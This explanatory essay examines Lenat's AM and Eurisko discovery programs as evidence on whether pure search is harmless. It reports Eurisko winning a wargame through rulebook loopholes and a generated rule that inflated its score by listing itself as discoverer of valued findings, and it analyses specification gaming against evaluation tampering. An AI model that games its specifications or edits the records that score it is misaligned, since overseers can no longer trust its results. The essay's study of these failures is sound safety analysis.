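# Eurisko and early symbolic discovery programs as evidence on whether search is harmless

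## Heuristic search, discovery programs and the claim that search is harmless

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, developed the program Eurisko between 1976 and the early 1980s. It searched for new ideas in several fields, from number theory to circuit design, and for better rules to guide its own search. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported the two episodes that made it famous. In 1981 and 1982 it designed imaginary space fleets that won a national wargame tournament, largely by exploiting gaps in the rulebook. One of the rules it generated also reached nearly the highest possible score by entering its own name as a discoverer of highly rated findings.

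Writers on AI safety have cited both stories because Eurisko looks so unthreatening. It ran on office machines, a person could read every rule in it, and all it did was search. If such a program can end up cheating, there is reason to doubt that search alone is safe. Whether the stories support that doubt depends on what search is and what people mean by calling it harmless.

### Searching a space of possibilities

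In computing, search means generating possible answers and testing them until one passes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the classic account in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a prize lecture printed in 1976. In their account, stating a problem means supplying a test that a solution must pass and a generator that produces candidates. The search space is everything the generator could produce.

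Their example is a school equation, such as 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. A crude generator tries whole numbers in order, and a test checks whether both sides are equal. At 0 the two sides are 3 and 15; at 1, 8 and 17; at 2, 13 and 19; at 3, 18 and 21; at 4 both are 23, and the search ends. This works only because the answer is a small whole number. If it were 4.37, the program would go on counting forever.

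A better generator uses the form of the equation. An answer looks like "X = something", so the 2X on the right is out of place. Subtracting it from both sides leaves 3X + 3 = 15. The 3 on the left is also out of place, and subtracting it from both sides leaves 3X = 12. Dividing by 3 gives X = 4. Each step removes one difference between the current equation and the form of an answer, and none has to be undone. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

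Most problems offer no such direct route. If each step of a search opens B possibilities and a solution lies D steps deep, the number of paths is B to the power D. With ten options at each step, six steps give a million paths and twelve give a trillion. Eurisko's wargame had far more possibilities. Lenat estimated that a ship had 50 parameters with about ten values each, which makes roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could hold up to a hundred of them. A machine that checked a billion designs a second would need 10⁴¹ seconds to check every possible ship, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

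Programs cope with such spaces by using heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, written as conditions and actions, that suggests, judges or discards steps in a search. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson gives an example from Lenat's work on mathematics: if a concept has few examples, try making a more general version of it. This isn't guaranteed to help, but it only has to help often enough to be worth the time.

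Heuristics work only where the search space has some pattern. Newell and Simon pointed out that if solutions were scattered at random, no method could do better than luck. They compared the chess programs of the day, which sometimes grew search trees of a million branches or more, with grandmasters, who seldom explored more than a hundred because they knew which branches to ignore. A drawback is that good heuristics steer a search towards whatever pattern the space contains, even if the people who set the problem didn't know it was there.

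### What "symbolic" means

Eurisko was a symbolic program, so it stored its knowledge as explicit rules and records that a person can read, whereas a neural network stores its knowledge in a mass of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Eurisko kept one record, called a unit, for each concept, and each unit had named properties called slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame, had a slot for the classes of weapon it belonged to. Its Worth slot held a score from 0 to 1000, which had fallen from 500 to 100 after ships that relied on energy guns kept losing simulated battles. Its MyCreator slot held the name of the person or heuristic that had made the unit, in this case Lenat.

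Records like these are mostly tame. But in a symbol system as Newell and Simon defined it, an expression can stand for a process, and the system can carry out that process and modify any expression in arbitrary ways. A program can therefore edit its own rules. Most programs do not do this, but Eurisko did, because Lenat stored its heuristics as units like any others, so that heuristics could examine, change and create heuristics.

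### Lenat and the early discovery programs

Lenat (1950–2023) studied physics and mathematics, took a course in artificial intelligence in 1971 and went to Stanford for his doctorate the next year. Stanford was already home to DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) gives a detailed history of the program. It used data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. DENDRAL first used knowledge of chemistry to rule out whole classes of structure. It then listed every remaining arrangement of the atoms exactly once, predicted the fragments each would yield, and rejected those that did not fit the measurement.

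In one demonstration session, the user enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and some constraints, including that the molecule has no rings of three or four atoms. The program produces 18 partial structures, expands part of them to get 29, and expands the rest to get 47 complete molecules. It draws the ones the user asks for, and the user then exits.

Lenat classed DENDRAL as problem solving because its question was set before the program started. A discovery program instead searches for new concepts, conjectures or designs. As a student, Lenat wrote Beings, a collection of about a hundred small expert routines that cooperated to write other programs. He got it to reproduce a well-known program that could learn to recognise arches made of blocks, but was disappointed that Beings could do nothing else. He told Johnson that a very specific target "makes it too easy to get there", and he decided to build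 "a program that doesn't know where it's going".

Lenat earned his doctorate in 1976 with AM, the Automated Mathematician. He gave it elementary set theory and several hundred heuristics, but no theorem to prove. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some of the heuristics guided AM towards promising topics and experiments, while others rated its discoveries for utility and "interestingness". Its direct successor, Eurisko, whose name is Greek for "I discover", could explore heuristics as well. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe its work on chip design as a loop of generating a new device, working out what the device did and evaluating the result. Lenat thought that a discovery program should use the same methods in several fields and make at least a few useful discoveries that were new to mankind. He judged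 that Eurisko met this standard and AM did not.

For the safety question, the difference that matters most between DENDRAL and these later programs is where the test came from. DENDRAL checked its candidates against a reading from a laboratory instrument. A program with no set question has no such reading to check against, so AM and Eurisko depended heavily on ratings that heuristics inside the program produced. (Fleet design was a partial exception, since a simulated battle has a winner.)

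### The benign search claim

The benign search claim is that a program which only searches for good outputs is safe in a way that an agent is not, because the program has no aims of its own and stops once it returns a result. An agent, here, is a system that chooses actions to bring about some state of its surroundings.

DENDRAL is the best example in support of the claim that search is harmless. A more powerful DENDRAL would list the right molecules sooner. It would not try to get a bigger computer or prevent its own shutdown, because its process of enumerating structures and comparing fragments does not refer to either. Someone could use its output to make a poison, but the danger would then come from that person. Newell and Simon also included a stopping point in their definition of heuristic search, in which a system modifies structures "until it produces a solution structure".

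The LessWrong post *Two senses of “optimizer”* distinguishes an optimizer that solves a computational optimization problem, as a linear program solver does, from one that pushes its environment in a certain direction, as humans do. People who call search harmless hold that a program can be very good at solving optimization problems without pushing on its environment at all, and that getting better at solving them does not by itself make it start doing so.

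A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A reader commenting on *Two senses of “optimizer”* objected that the solver is part of the world, because the formula and the algorithm exist as physical states of a real computer, and worried about what happens when the guardrails fail. The reply was that the distinction between the two senses holds even if one thinks of the computer as a physical object. This seems right for SAT solvers. The solver does change memory cells, but only in the course of finding values for a formula, and nothing in it favours changes anywhere else.

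Still, the objection points to something the simple claim leaves out. DENDRAL was harmless partly because its candidates were diagrams of molecules, which do nothing while the program checks them. Some of Eurisko's candidates were heuristics, and testing a heuristic means running it. A running heuristic can create and alter records, possibly including the ones that hold the scores.

The claim that a search stops when it finds a solution also applies less well to a discovery program, which has no solution to stop at. Eurisko worked through lists of tasks and added new ones as it went, while Lenat let it run overnight and read the results in the morning. Continuing to run does not by itself give a program aims, just as it does not give a clock aims.

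### Gaming a rule and tampering with a score

Specification gaming means scoring well by following the letter of a goal or rulebook in a way its author did not intend. Evaluation tampering means scoring well by changing the records or code that do the scoring. Suppose a school offers a prize to every child who reads twenty books over the summer. A girl who reads the twenty thinnest picture books in the library is gaming the specification. A boy who reads nothing and draws twenty stars beside his name on the classroom chart is tampering with the evaluation.

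The school needs different remedies for the two children. It can deal with the picture books by rewriting the rule, perhaps with a minimum number of pages, though it should expect some child to find another gap. No rewording will help with the stars, so the school has to hang the chart where children cannot reach it. Eurisko's history includes both remedies. The tournament organisers changed their rules after the 1981 win, and Eurisko won again under the new ones. After the episode of the self-crediting rule, Lenat set aside a small core of code that the program's own rules could not modify.

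The distinction can blur when a programmer lets every candidate edit the score sheet, since a candidate that does so breaks no rule, and one could call the problem a badly written specification. But the terms are worth keeping apart because the damage differs. The girl's twenty stars still mean that she read twenty books, but once the boy has tampered with the chart, the teacher can no longer learn anything from it about his reading.

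### Three questions for the cases

People who retell the Eurisko stories tend to run several worries together. Three questions separate them:

- Did the search find solutions that its author did not intend?
- Could the products of the search alter the scoring that selected them?
- Did anything in the system pursue an aim across changing circumstances?

Unintended solutions are the least troubling finding. People run searches because they don't know the answer yet, and someone who claims that search is harmless can accept surprises as long as somebody inspects the output. The fleets also upset the expectations of the game's designers, not Lenat's intentions, since he wanted to win the tournament and was content to do so through loopholes.

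Scoring that the products can alter is a more serious problem, because the claim that search is harmless depends on a test that the search cannot change. The molecules on DENDRAL's list, for example, could not edit the spectrum they were tested against. When products can edit their own scores, a high score is no longer evidence of a good product, because it may be the result of tampering. Such tampering does not imply that the product has aims, since selection keeps a chance edit that raises the score just as it keeps a useful one.

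Evidence that a program has an aim would be that it reaches the same result by a different route when its usual route is closed, as a dog looks for a way round a fence to get at something on the other side. One could test this by renaming a record, locking a file or changing the rules of the game. A rule that keeps performing its one fixed action, and now fails, had no aim in this sense, however greedy its effects looked. If the system found another way to the same end without a person redirecting it, that would be very hard to square with the claim that search is harmless.

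## AM, the 1976 program that could not change its own rules

AM carried out the same kind of search as Eurisko, but Lenat wrote its heuristics in advance, and the program had almost no means of changing them. It is therefore a good comparison case, because its results had very little influence over the rules used to evaluate them.

### Concepts, heuristics and an agenda

*AM*, Lenat's doctoral thesis (1976), describes a program that started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, union and equality. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, known examples, generalizations and Worth. Most slots were empty at first, and all AM did was pick a slot of some concept and try to fill it. Lenat gave it no concept of number and no way to prove anything.

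Lenat later put the number of heuristics at 243. According to the thesis, an action in a heuristic could have only three kinds of effect:

- It could add a task to the agenda, AM's list of things to do.
- It could create a new concept.
- It could add an entry to some concept's slot, or delete one.

AM never had time for everything. A couple of hundred concepts with ten or twenty empty slots each gave about 4,000 possible tasks, and a task took ten or twenty seconds, so a run of a few hours covered a small fraction of them. What made the program look clever or stupid was the order in which it did things. Each task on the agenda came with one or more reasons for doing it, each reason had a rating out of 1000, and AM took the task with the highest overall rating. For a task that performs act A on slot F of concept C, with reasons rated R₁, R₂ and so on, the overall rating was

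√(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2 × Worth of A + 0.3 × Worth of F + 0.5 × Worth of C),

with the first factor capped at 1.

Lenat illustrates the formula with the task of checking examples of prime numbers. He had given checking a Worth of 100 and the Examples slot a Worth of 700, and he assumed a Worth of 800 for the concept of primes, so the weighted sum is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The four reasons for the task, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, give a factor of 0.648. Multiplying the two gives the task a rating of 408, which also set its budget at about 41 seconds of processor time and 204 cells of memory.

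Lenat called AM's formula for ranking tasks an ad hoc guess, and his experiments suggested that its exact form hardly mattered. AM's choice of tasks depended more on how it rated the individual reasons for each one. Each heuristic that proposed a task had its own formula for rating the reason it gave. Lenat wrote all of these formulae by hand, and AM could not make new ones.

### From lists to Goldbach's conjecture

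AM's path to numbers began with a test of whether two lists are equal. To collect examples, AM ran the test on random pairs of lists. In Lenat's illustration, two of 244 pairs pass. One heuristic proposed a looser version of any test that passed only very rarely. It rated its reason for the proposal at three times the ratio of failures to passes, here 3 × 242/2 = 363. The looser test was true of any two lists of the same length.

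The next step, Task 44, used an operation that Lenat called CANONIZE. It takes a loose test and a strict one, and looks for a way to rewrite things so that any two that passed the loose test will then pass the strict one. Here the loose test was "same length" and the strict one was "equal". AM replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so that (a b c) and (x y z) both became (T T T). It then made a concept out of the lists in this standard form, which Lenat named "Numbers".

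AM reached multiplication at Task 57, through an operation that replaces each item in one bag with a copy of a second bag and combines the copies. Applied to a bag of two Ts and a bag of three Ts, it gives a bag of six Ts. AM reached the same operation by three other routes: repeated addition, forming all the pairs from two sets, and counting the subsets of a set. When the four routes agreed, multiplication gained a high Worth.

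From here the thesis gives a record of the run. Lenat tidied its wording and left out tasks that led elsewhere. At Task 65 AM collected examples of a new operation, Divisors-of, which lists the numbers that divide evenly into a given number. For 6 it gives 1, 2, 3 and 6. A heuristic for looking at extreme cases then produced Task 66, a search for numbers with very few divisors. AM found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), 24 with two and 11 with three.

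The 11 numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares. AM found this by taking one of them, 49, and looking up which other concepts it belonged to. It was an odd number and a perfect square, and only the second was true of the other ten. At Task 67 AM took the square roots of these numbers, and every root had exactly two divisors. The converse also held. AM estimated the chance of a coincidence at below one in a thousand and raised the Worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call them "Primes".

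At Task 79, AM looked at the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12 these are 12, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. AM generated 13 guesses about such lists and tested them on 26 numbers, and two survived. One was that every list includes a product made only of primes. In the next task, AM found that there is never more than one such product, which is the unique factorization theorem.

AM then treated addition in the same way. It generated the conjecture that every number is the sum of two primes, found that 11 is not, and weakened "always" to "usually". At Task 106 it collected 18 numbers that are such sums and compared them with the even numbers. This produced Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

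AM printed a warning that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". The warning came from a template in a rule Lenat had written, which attached a note to each concept AM made by looking at extreme cases. The note for primes was that conjectures linking them with multiplication or division would probably be useful. Unique factorization fits that description, but Goldbach's conjecture is about addition. Lenat thought the warning was correct.

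### Hits, misses and the slowdown

AM grew from 115 concepts to about 300 before it ran out of time and memory. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a later version of the thesis chapter on results, counts about 130 of 200 new concepts as acceptable, meaning that one could defend the program's reasons for at least exploring them. About two dozen of those 130 were significant. The remaining 60 or 70 new concepts were "real losers". Lenat made all these judgments himself.

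Two of AM's ideas were new to Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program. One was the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined in 1915. The other was a geometric use for Goldbach's conjecture. Adding two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime (counting 0 and 1 as prime) can give a result within one degree of any angle up to 180 degrees.

Some of AM's poor concepts came from a weakness in its ratings. The operation "Compose" chains two operations together. If Compose rated highly, AM would look for examples of it, and an obvious one was to chain Compose with itself. Chaining the result with itself gave an operation that needed five other operations as inputs and had almost no use. This resembles specification gaming, since the program did what its ratings favoured and produced junk. It is not evaluation tampering, because nothing had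 changed the ratings.

The chapter reports the discoveries as the work of unguided runs, and estimates that a user who steered well could make AM two or three times faster. It also concedes that only a human developer fully developed the very best examples. The thesis gives a small example. AM had stopped exploring the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way. When Lenat repeated the session and a user told the program to keep going, it found that the odd numbers of this kind are the primes plus two.

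AM did worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. Lenat first attributed this to the program's lack of rules for making rules. Its heuristics were "compiled hindsight" about sets and simple operations, and it had no way to work out what mattered in number theory. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or even the idea of one number being greater than another.

### Why it worked at all

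By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation, which also made the early success look less impressive. AM and Eurisko ran in Lisp, a programming language that stores a program as a list, so one program can easily take another apart and rebuild it. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code, called a predicate, that returned true or false. Lenat's example is SetOfSets, a set whose members are all sets. Its code checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. To generalize the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both checks. The new code picked out lists whose members are all lists, which happens to be a sensible concept. AM created a record for it and searched for examples.

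Lenat concluded that AM had been searching through small Lisp predicates rather than mathematical ideas as such. Simple mathematical functions have short definitions in Lisp, and a small change to one often produces another useful function. He credited this fit between Lisp and mathematics to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and Alonzo Church, the logician whose theory of functions it drew on. AM's success, he wrote, looked "much more like a fluke". AM slowed down for the same reason. As it built concepts on top of concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random change to code that long seldom gives anything useful.

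In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987) pointed out that Lenat had by then given three explanations: missing heuristics, the fit with Lisp, and most recently a lack of common knowledge about the world. Dietterich noted that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. He guessed that AM's operations for combining concepts generated a space so full of interesting mathematics that almost any search would find some. He also thought that AM rarely altered code, in which case the fit with Lisp would not matter much.

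His one piece of evidence was that Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had applied a set of such operations by brute force, without touching the internal code of the starting concepts. The operations produced addition, multiplication, squares, square roots, division, logarithms and several others. That counts against the idea that AM needed clever guidance to reach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about AM's later results, since neither primes nor Goldbach's conjecture is on Dietterich's list.

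### What the thesis described and what the program did

Dietterich accepted that AM had done what Lenat described, and asked why it worked. Two British researchers, Ritchie and Hanna (1984), had already questioned Lenat's description. They used AM to illustrate a general fault in artificial intelligence research: people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas in them, which left others with nothing firm to build on. They argued that AM performed impressively but that its techniques were obscure.

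Lenat saw the criticism before it was published and drafted a reply in October 1982. He agreed with the general point but wished the critics had picked someone else's program. He admitted that his account had been sloppy in places, but argued that it couldn't have been too sloppy, because the critics had worked out the right answer for themselves in each case.

AM kept the heuristics that suggested new tasks in a separate list and ran all of them whenever the top rating on its agenda fell below a certain level, although the thesis presents the choice of the top task as the whole control structure. The program also often combined several heuristics in one block of code, while the thesis prints each as a separate rule. Lenat estimated that, counted as they appeared in the code, there were about 150 rules rather than 243, some of them very big. He also agreed that much of AM's power came from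 writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, a process the thesis had left obscure.

A reader of the thesis could follow in outline what AM had done but could not confidently rebuild the program. Ritchie noted in *Learning from am* (1991) that very little later work had built on the apparent breakthrough.

Lenat and Brown's published reply directly followed the critique in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. They develop the argument about Lisp, explaining why short Lisp definitions make good raw material, and go on to ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs discover. That is a good question, but the reply does not answer Ritchie and Hanna, who had asked which pieces of code produced AM's results.

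### A bag of Ts and the name "Numbers"

Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to answering that question because he partly rebuilt both AM and Eurisko. Even so, it was hard to establish what AM had done. Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM reached primes by finding that some factorizations consist of just two numbers, but in the printed run AM reached them by counting divisors.

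Haase's most telling case is CANONIZE, the operation that turned lists into numbers. It left AM with a special kind of bag that contained only Ts. A mathematician reads (T T T) as the number three, meaning whatever all collections of three things have in common. AM had no concept of that. It had one sample bag for each size, and according to Haase it was Lenat who connected those samples with the classes they stood for, when he named the concept "Numbers".

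Haase conceded that one could dismiss this as a philosophical complaint, since a bag of Ts is a good way to write a whole number and the operations that AM defined on these bags did behave like addition and multiplication. But he also found a practical consequence. CANONIZE could only recognise a few built-in ways of altering a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. A bag of Ts has no internal structure to work on, so CANONIZE could not process its own output, and AM used it only once. If AM had formed the general idea of grouping things that are alike in some respect, it could have applied that idea again, for instance to get fractions from pairs of whole numbers.

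Lenat himself came to think that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, since he had supplied it with bags from the start and bags are the natural way to represent what arithmetic works on. The printed run can also make AM look more capable than it was, because the program printed reasons in fluent English, such as that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. Lenat acknowledged in the thesis that these sentences were fixed strings, and that AM could only check whether two of them were identical.

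The name "Primes" added much less. AM's definition, numbers with exactly two divisors, is the textbook one, so anyone who read the code would have recognised it.

### Whether a rule could raise its own standing

Eurisko's self-crediting rule needed a score of its own to raise. AM rated concepts, tasks and the reasons behind tasks, but a heuristic was only an entry in one of a concept's slots, with no Worth slot of its own. A heuristic in AM therefore had no score to raise, though this is inferred from the program's design and not from any experiment.

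The closest AM came to self-favouring was the note it attached to primes. When AM created the concept, it also created this note, a rule that favoured certain conjectures about primes. AM could adjust the Worth of the concepts involved when it later checked a conjecture, so a concept might gain Worth from a note written when it was created. But the note and the heuristic that produced it could not have received any credit themselves. Lenat also wrote the note's template, and AM could only fill in the blanks.

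No lock kept AM's heuristics away from one another. They were entries in slots, and adding or deleting such entries was one of the three things that an action could do. The obstacle was that Lenat had allowed the conditions to be any Lisp code at all, and he wrote in the thesis that this freedom made it hard for AM to inspect its heuristics or make new ones. After 1976 he tried letting the heuristics work on each other, and Lenat reported that the results were terrible "time after time", because many of the chunks of code they had to modify were over a page long. (The limit of three effects is also only as reliable as the rest of the thesis's account of the rules, and a large lump of code might have done other things.)

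In Eurisko, Lenat removed both obstacles by giving each heuristic its own Worth and splitting its code into many small slots that other heuristics could edit.

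## How Eurisko created and judged its own rules

Lenat began Eurisko in 1976, assuming that finding useful heuristics is the same kind of task as finding useful mathematical concepts, so a program like AM could do both. He needed about six years to make that work, and he mostly changed how the program stored its rules.

### A record for every concept

Lenat prints the whole unit for the energy gun. A shortened version looks like this:

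| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj |
| Worth | 100 |
| InitialWorth | 500 |
| MyWorth | 400 |
| MyInitialWorth | 500 |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 |
| FocusTask | FocusOnEnergyGun |
| MyCreator | DLenat |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19:46 |

The prefix "My" marks facts about a record itself rather than the thing it describes. In the energy gun's record, the MyCreator slot names Lenat, who typed the record in, whereas a Creator slot would name whoever invented the gun. Lenat wanted the prefix because ordinary statements are ambiguous. "The size of ships is large" could mean that each ship is big, that there are many ships, or that the records about ships take up a lot of memory.

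Eurisko's record for the energy gun had separate Worth and MyWorth ratings. Worth rated how useful energy guns are on a ship, so lost battles lowered it. MyWorth rated how useful the record had been to Eurisko. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent some time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and found very little. A record could also lose MyWorth by being bulky or wasting processor time.

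Eurisko could lower a score correctly but for the wrong reason. Energy guns lost because a ship with enough armour was immune to them. Eurisko instead inferred that a weapon which can't hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule anyway, but it came from a misdiagnosis, which nobody could detect from the score of 100.

The other slots held material for heuristics to work on. The Rarity slot recorded that Eurisko had examined nine weapons, one of them an energy gun. FocusOnEnergyGun was a task with its own unit, which listed each time the program had worked on it, how long that took and what resulted. A heuristic could examine such a history and find, for instance, that work on some topic was usually slow but fruitful.

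Every kind of slot also had a unit. The unit for IsA had a Worth of 600 and listed Examples as its inverse, so when the program listed the energy gun as a defensive weapon, it also added the gun to the examples of defensive weapons. Eurisko could therefore invent a new kind of slot the same way it invented a new kind of number.

### Topics, tasks and heuristics

AM had a single agenda, whereas Eurisko had one for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. Lenat wanted the program to stay with a subject through dull stretches because he thought a researcher who leaves a field whenever progress slows will make only superficial discoveries. The agendas could also change. In one run, Eurisko split the games agenda into one for the wargame and one for the rest, then merged them days later when it ran short of things to try in the wargame.

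Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, such as finding some prime numbers that read the same backwards. The inner loop chose a heuristic that might help with the task and ran it, which was supposed to take about a minute. Each loop selected something, carried it out, and reviewed what happened.

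Lenat (1981) logged a run on 20 March 1981 that illustrates the middle loop. Eurisko had no examples of perfect squares, and a heuristic called H7 proposed a task to find some, rated 825. The task stalled because the program had no recorded uses of squaring. H10 then proposed a task to collect some, rated 824, and Eurisko produced 200 of them. The original task returned with a rating of 412, with the delay listed among its reasons, and yielded 200 perfect squares.

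After each task, Eurisko checked how many heuristics had succeeded, how much time and space they had used, and whether the user was likely to still be interested. If a task failed, it usually put the task back on the agenda with new tasks that might remove the obstacle. When it reviewed a single heuristic, it noted only the time and space the heuristic had used and the units it had created.

To find heuristics for a task, Eurisko looked at those attached to the concept in question and to its generalizations. When several applied and nothing else separated them, it preferred rules that were more specific, ran faster, bothered the user less, had higher Worth and were older. Worth had more influence elsewhere, as the code of individual rules shows.

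Lenat stored Eurisko's loops as units, hoping the program would improve its own control code, but its attempts always produced bugs. He also let the program control the conversation. A user's request went onto the agenda with a very high but not infinite priority, and Eurisko handled interruptions quickly because of rules of courtesy, not because of anything built in. Lenat explained that researchers in artificial intelligence enjoyed watching a program keep control, while for mathematicians Eurisko had to "simulate being a quite subservient program".

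The rules of courtesy covered only requests made through Eurisko, so they did not prevent an operator from stopping the program. During Task 118 of the March run the operator, presumably Lenat, broke into the underlying Lisp system, halted Eurisko in the middle of a calculation and opened two of its heuristics in an editor.

### From sixty lines to three

In the years after AM, each of Lenat's heuristics had two working parts, an IF and a THEN. Each part was one large block of Lisp, and the editing operations inherited from AM almost always ruined it.

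He solved this by looking across the rules for code that did the same job. Many of them printed a message just before finishing, for example. He created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands into it and shortened them, since the slot's definition now covered what they had in common. He repeated this for other kinds of tests and actions until no heuristic had a plain IF or THEN left. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3.

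Small pieces helped partly because a short change is less likely to break something, and partly because the program could predict from each slot what kind of entry belonged there. An entry under ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, would be a series of calls that created units, usually by copying another unit with some changes, and would take about ten seconds per unit, so an edit could keep to that pattern. Edits to heuristics now often produced working heuristics, much as edits to AM's short definitions had often produced sensible mathematics.

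The set of slots had to keep growing, or the pieces would have become long again. Lenat's (1981) log for 24 March opens with 57 kinds of slot. A year later, *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) reported over a hundred attributes that had proved useful for describing heuristics alone. Eurisko defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In its work on circuits, the Parts slot came to hold dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries per device. A heuristic that looked for slots with three times the average number of entries proposed dividing Parts, and Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on.

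### Heuristics applied to heuristics

Because heuristics were units like any others, Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. (Eurisko later defined such a class anyway, mainly for what Lenat called aesthetic reasons, and kept it because running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts.)

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how one Eurisko rule produced another. The first rule, R22, finds two slots that can hold the same type of thing and creates a heuristic for studying what happens when both hold the same value. Eurisko applied R22 to the unit for functions, whose first and second arguments can both be numbers, and got R7, a rule for giving a function the same value for both arguments. R7 turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. When Eurisko applied R22 to a function's first argument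 and its result, it got a rule for seeking inputs that a function leaves unchanged.

A heuristic could also work on itself. R26 was useful but set off a lot of slow work. Eurisko applied R26 to R26 and produced a version that first checked whether there was plenty of processor time. The new version's Worth rose while the original's fell, until Eurisko archived the original.

Some of the changes Eurisko made to its own rules were trivial. Lenat (1981) recorded a run on 29 March in which the heuristic H1 met its own condition. H1 looks for operations that occasionally give excellent results but give poor ones more than four times in five, and proposes more specialized versions of them. H1 had such a record itself, so the program tried to specialize it and made five variants. One differed from the original only in a number inside its printing command, which changed from 13 to 5. Later in the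 run, Eurisko tried to generalize another heuristic, H4, by duplicating words in its short English label. It then found that the new unit did not differ from H4 in any slot that mattered, and marked it for destruction.

In the same run, the program reached the unit for Worth, made a copy in which the Worth of Worth was 71 instead of 305, and marked that copy for destruction too. The change would not have altered any other unit's score, but it shows that the concept Eurisko used for scoring was part of the space it searched, with no special status.

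Lenat wrote that a surprising fraction of attempts to generalize heuristics produced rules with no perceptible difference from the originals. By his count, Eurisko had synthesized over 300 heuristics about heuristics by 1982, and people had added another 25 by hand. Some of the 300 may have been near-copies of existing rules, so the count does not show that all of them were good ideas.

### The failed variant of H12

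The fullest account of Eurisko judging one of its own rules concerns a heuristic called H12, which the program had used many times. Another rule recommended trying to generalize any operator that had often succeeded, and heuristics counted as operators. That rule put generalizing H12 on the agenda, and Eurisko eventually took up the task.

Each heuristic had two tests of relevance. A quick one, If-Potentially-Relevant, screened out obvious misfits, and a slower one, If-Truly-Relevant, made the decision. The quick test of H12 joined its conditions with AND. One heuristic changed the AND to OR, creating a new rule, H12′.

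Lenat does not print the conditions, but suppose the quick test had been "this concept is a function and the program has used it". With OR in place of AND, every function passes, and so does every concept the program has used. H12′ did pass its quick test much more often than H12, but the slow test rejected all the extra candidates, so H12′ was truly relevant no more often. The new quick test also took about as long to run as the old one, so the change brought no benefit.

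Eurisko deleted H12′ and then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the If-Potentially-Relevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

One failure isn't enough to tell which of these lessons is right, and most of them were bound to be wrong or too broad. Eurisko therefore gave each rule only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how well it worked. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of the one about If-Potentially-Relevant.

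This is Lenat's own account, but the 1981 logs contain rules that fit it. Before Eurisko deleted a unit for poor performance, it ran a class of rules called HindSightRule on that unit. The log of 29 March also lists heuristics named HAvoid, HAvoid2 and HAvoid2AND, which sound like prohibitions of this kind, but it gives only their names.

The evidence against H12′ came from records of how often it proved relevant and how long it took. As far as Lenat's account shows, H12′ did not write those records, so they were a fair test of it. Other scores in Eurisko were less independent of the rules they measured.

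### How credit reached a rule

Eurisko recorded credit in two places. A unit's MyCreator slot held the name of the person or heuristic that created it, and a task on the agenda had a tag, such as "CreditTo H7", listing the heuristics that proposed it. When H1 suggested specializing something and H5 then chose which slot to change, the tag listed both.

Eurisko used these records to trace useless units back to their creators. H2, labelled "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", ran after any task that had created new units. It looked up the creditors of those units and picked out the ones whose products had never been of use. If such a creditor had a Worth of 175 or less, H2 ran the hindsight rules on it and deleted it.

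Neither Lenat's papers nor the log shows how many points a good discovery earned for the unit that created it, or whether that unit's own creator got a share. The papers name qualities that raised or lowered a unit's score but give no formula, and the log abbreviates the part of H2 that does the computing. The programmer White_Flame, who found the program's files in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death, says in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's papers "carefully avoided technical implementation details".

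The effect of a rule's Worth on what it produced is much clearer, because the log of 29 March prints some of H1's code. When H1 proposed a task, it rated the task at the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the concept the task was about. With H1 at 700 and the concept at 500, the task would get 600. If H1 rose to 900, the same task would get 700 and move up the agenda.

H1 also set the Worth of the conjectures it made. Half of a conjecture's Worth depended on how close the operation's success rate was to one in ten. The other half was again the average of H1's Worth and the concept's Worth, so a rise of 200 points in H1's Worth would add 50 points to the Worth of each conjecture it made. If high-scoring conjectures raised the Worth of the rule that made them, as the CreditTo tags suggest, a rule with a high Worth would tend to gain more, even without any cheating.

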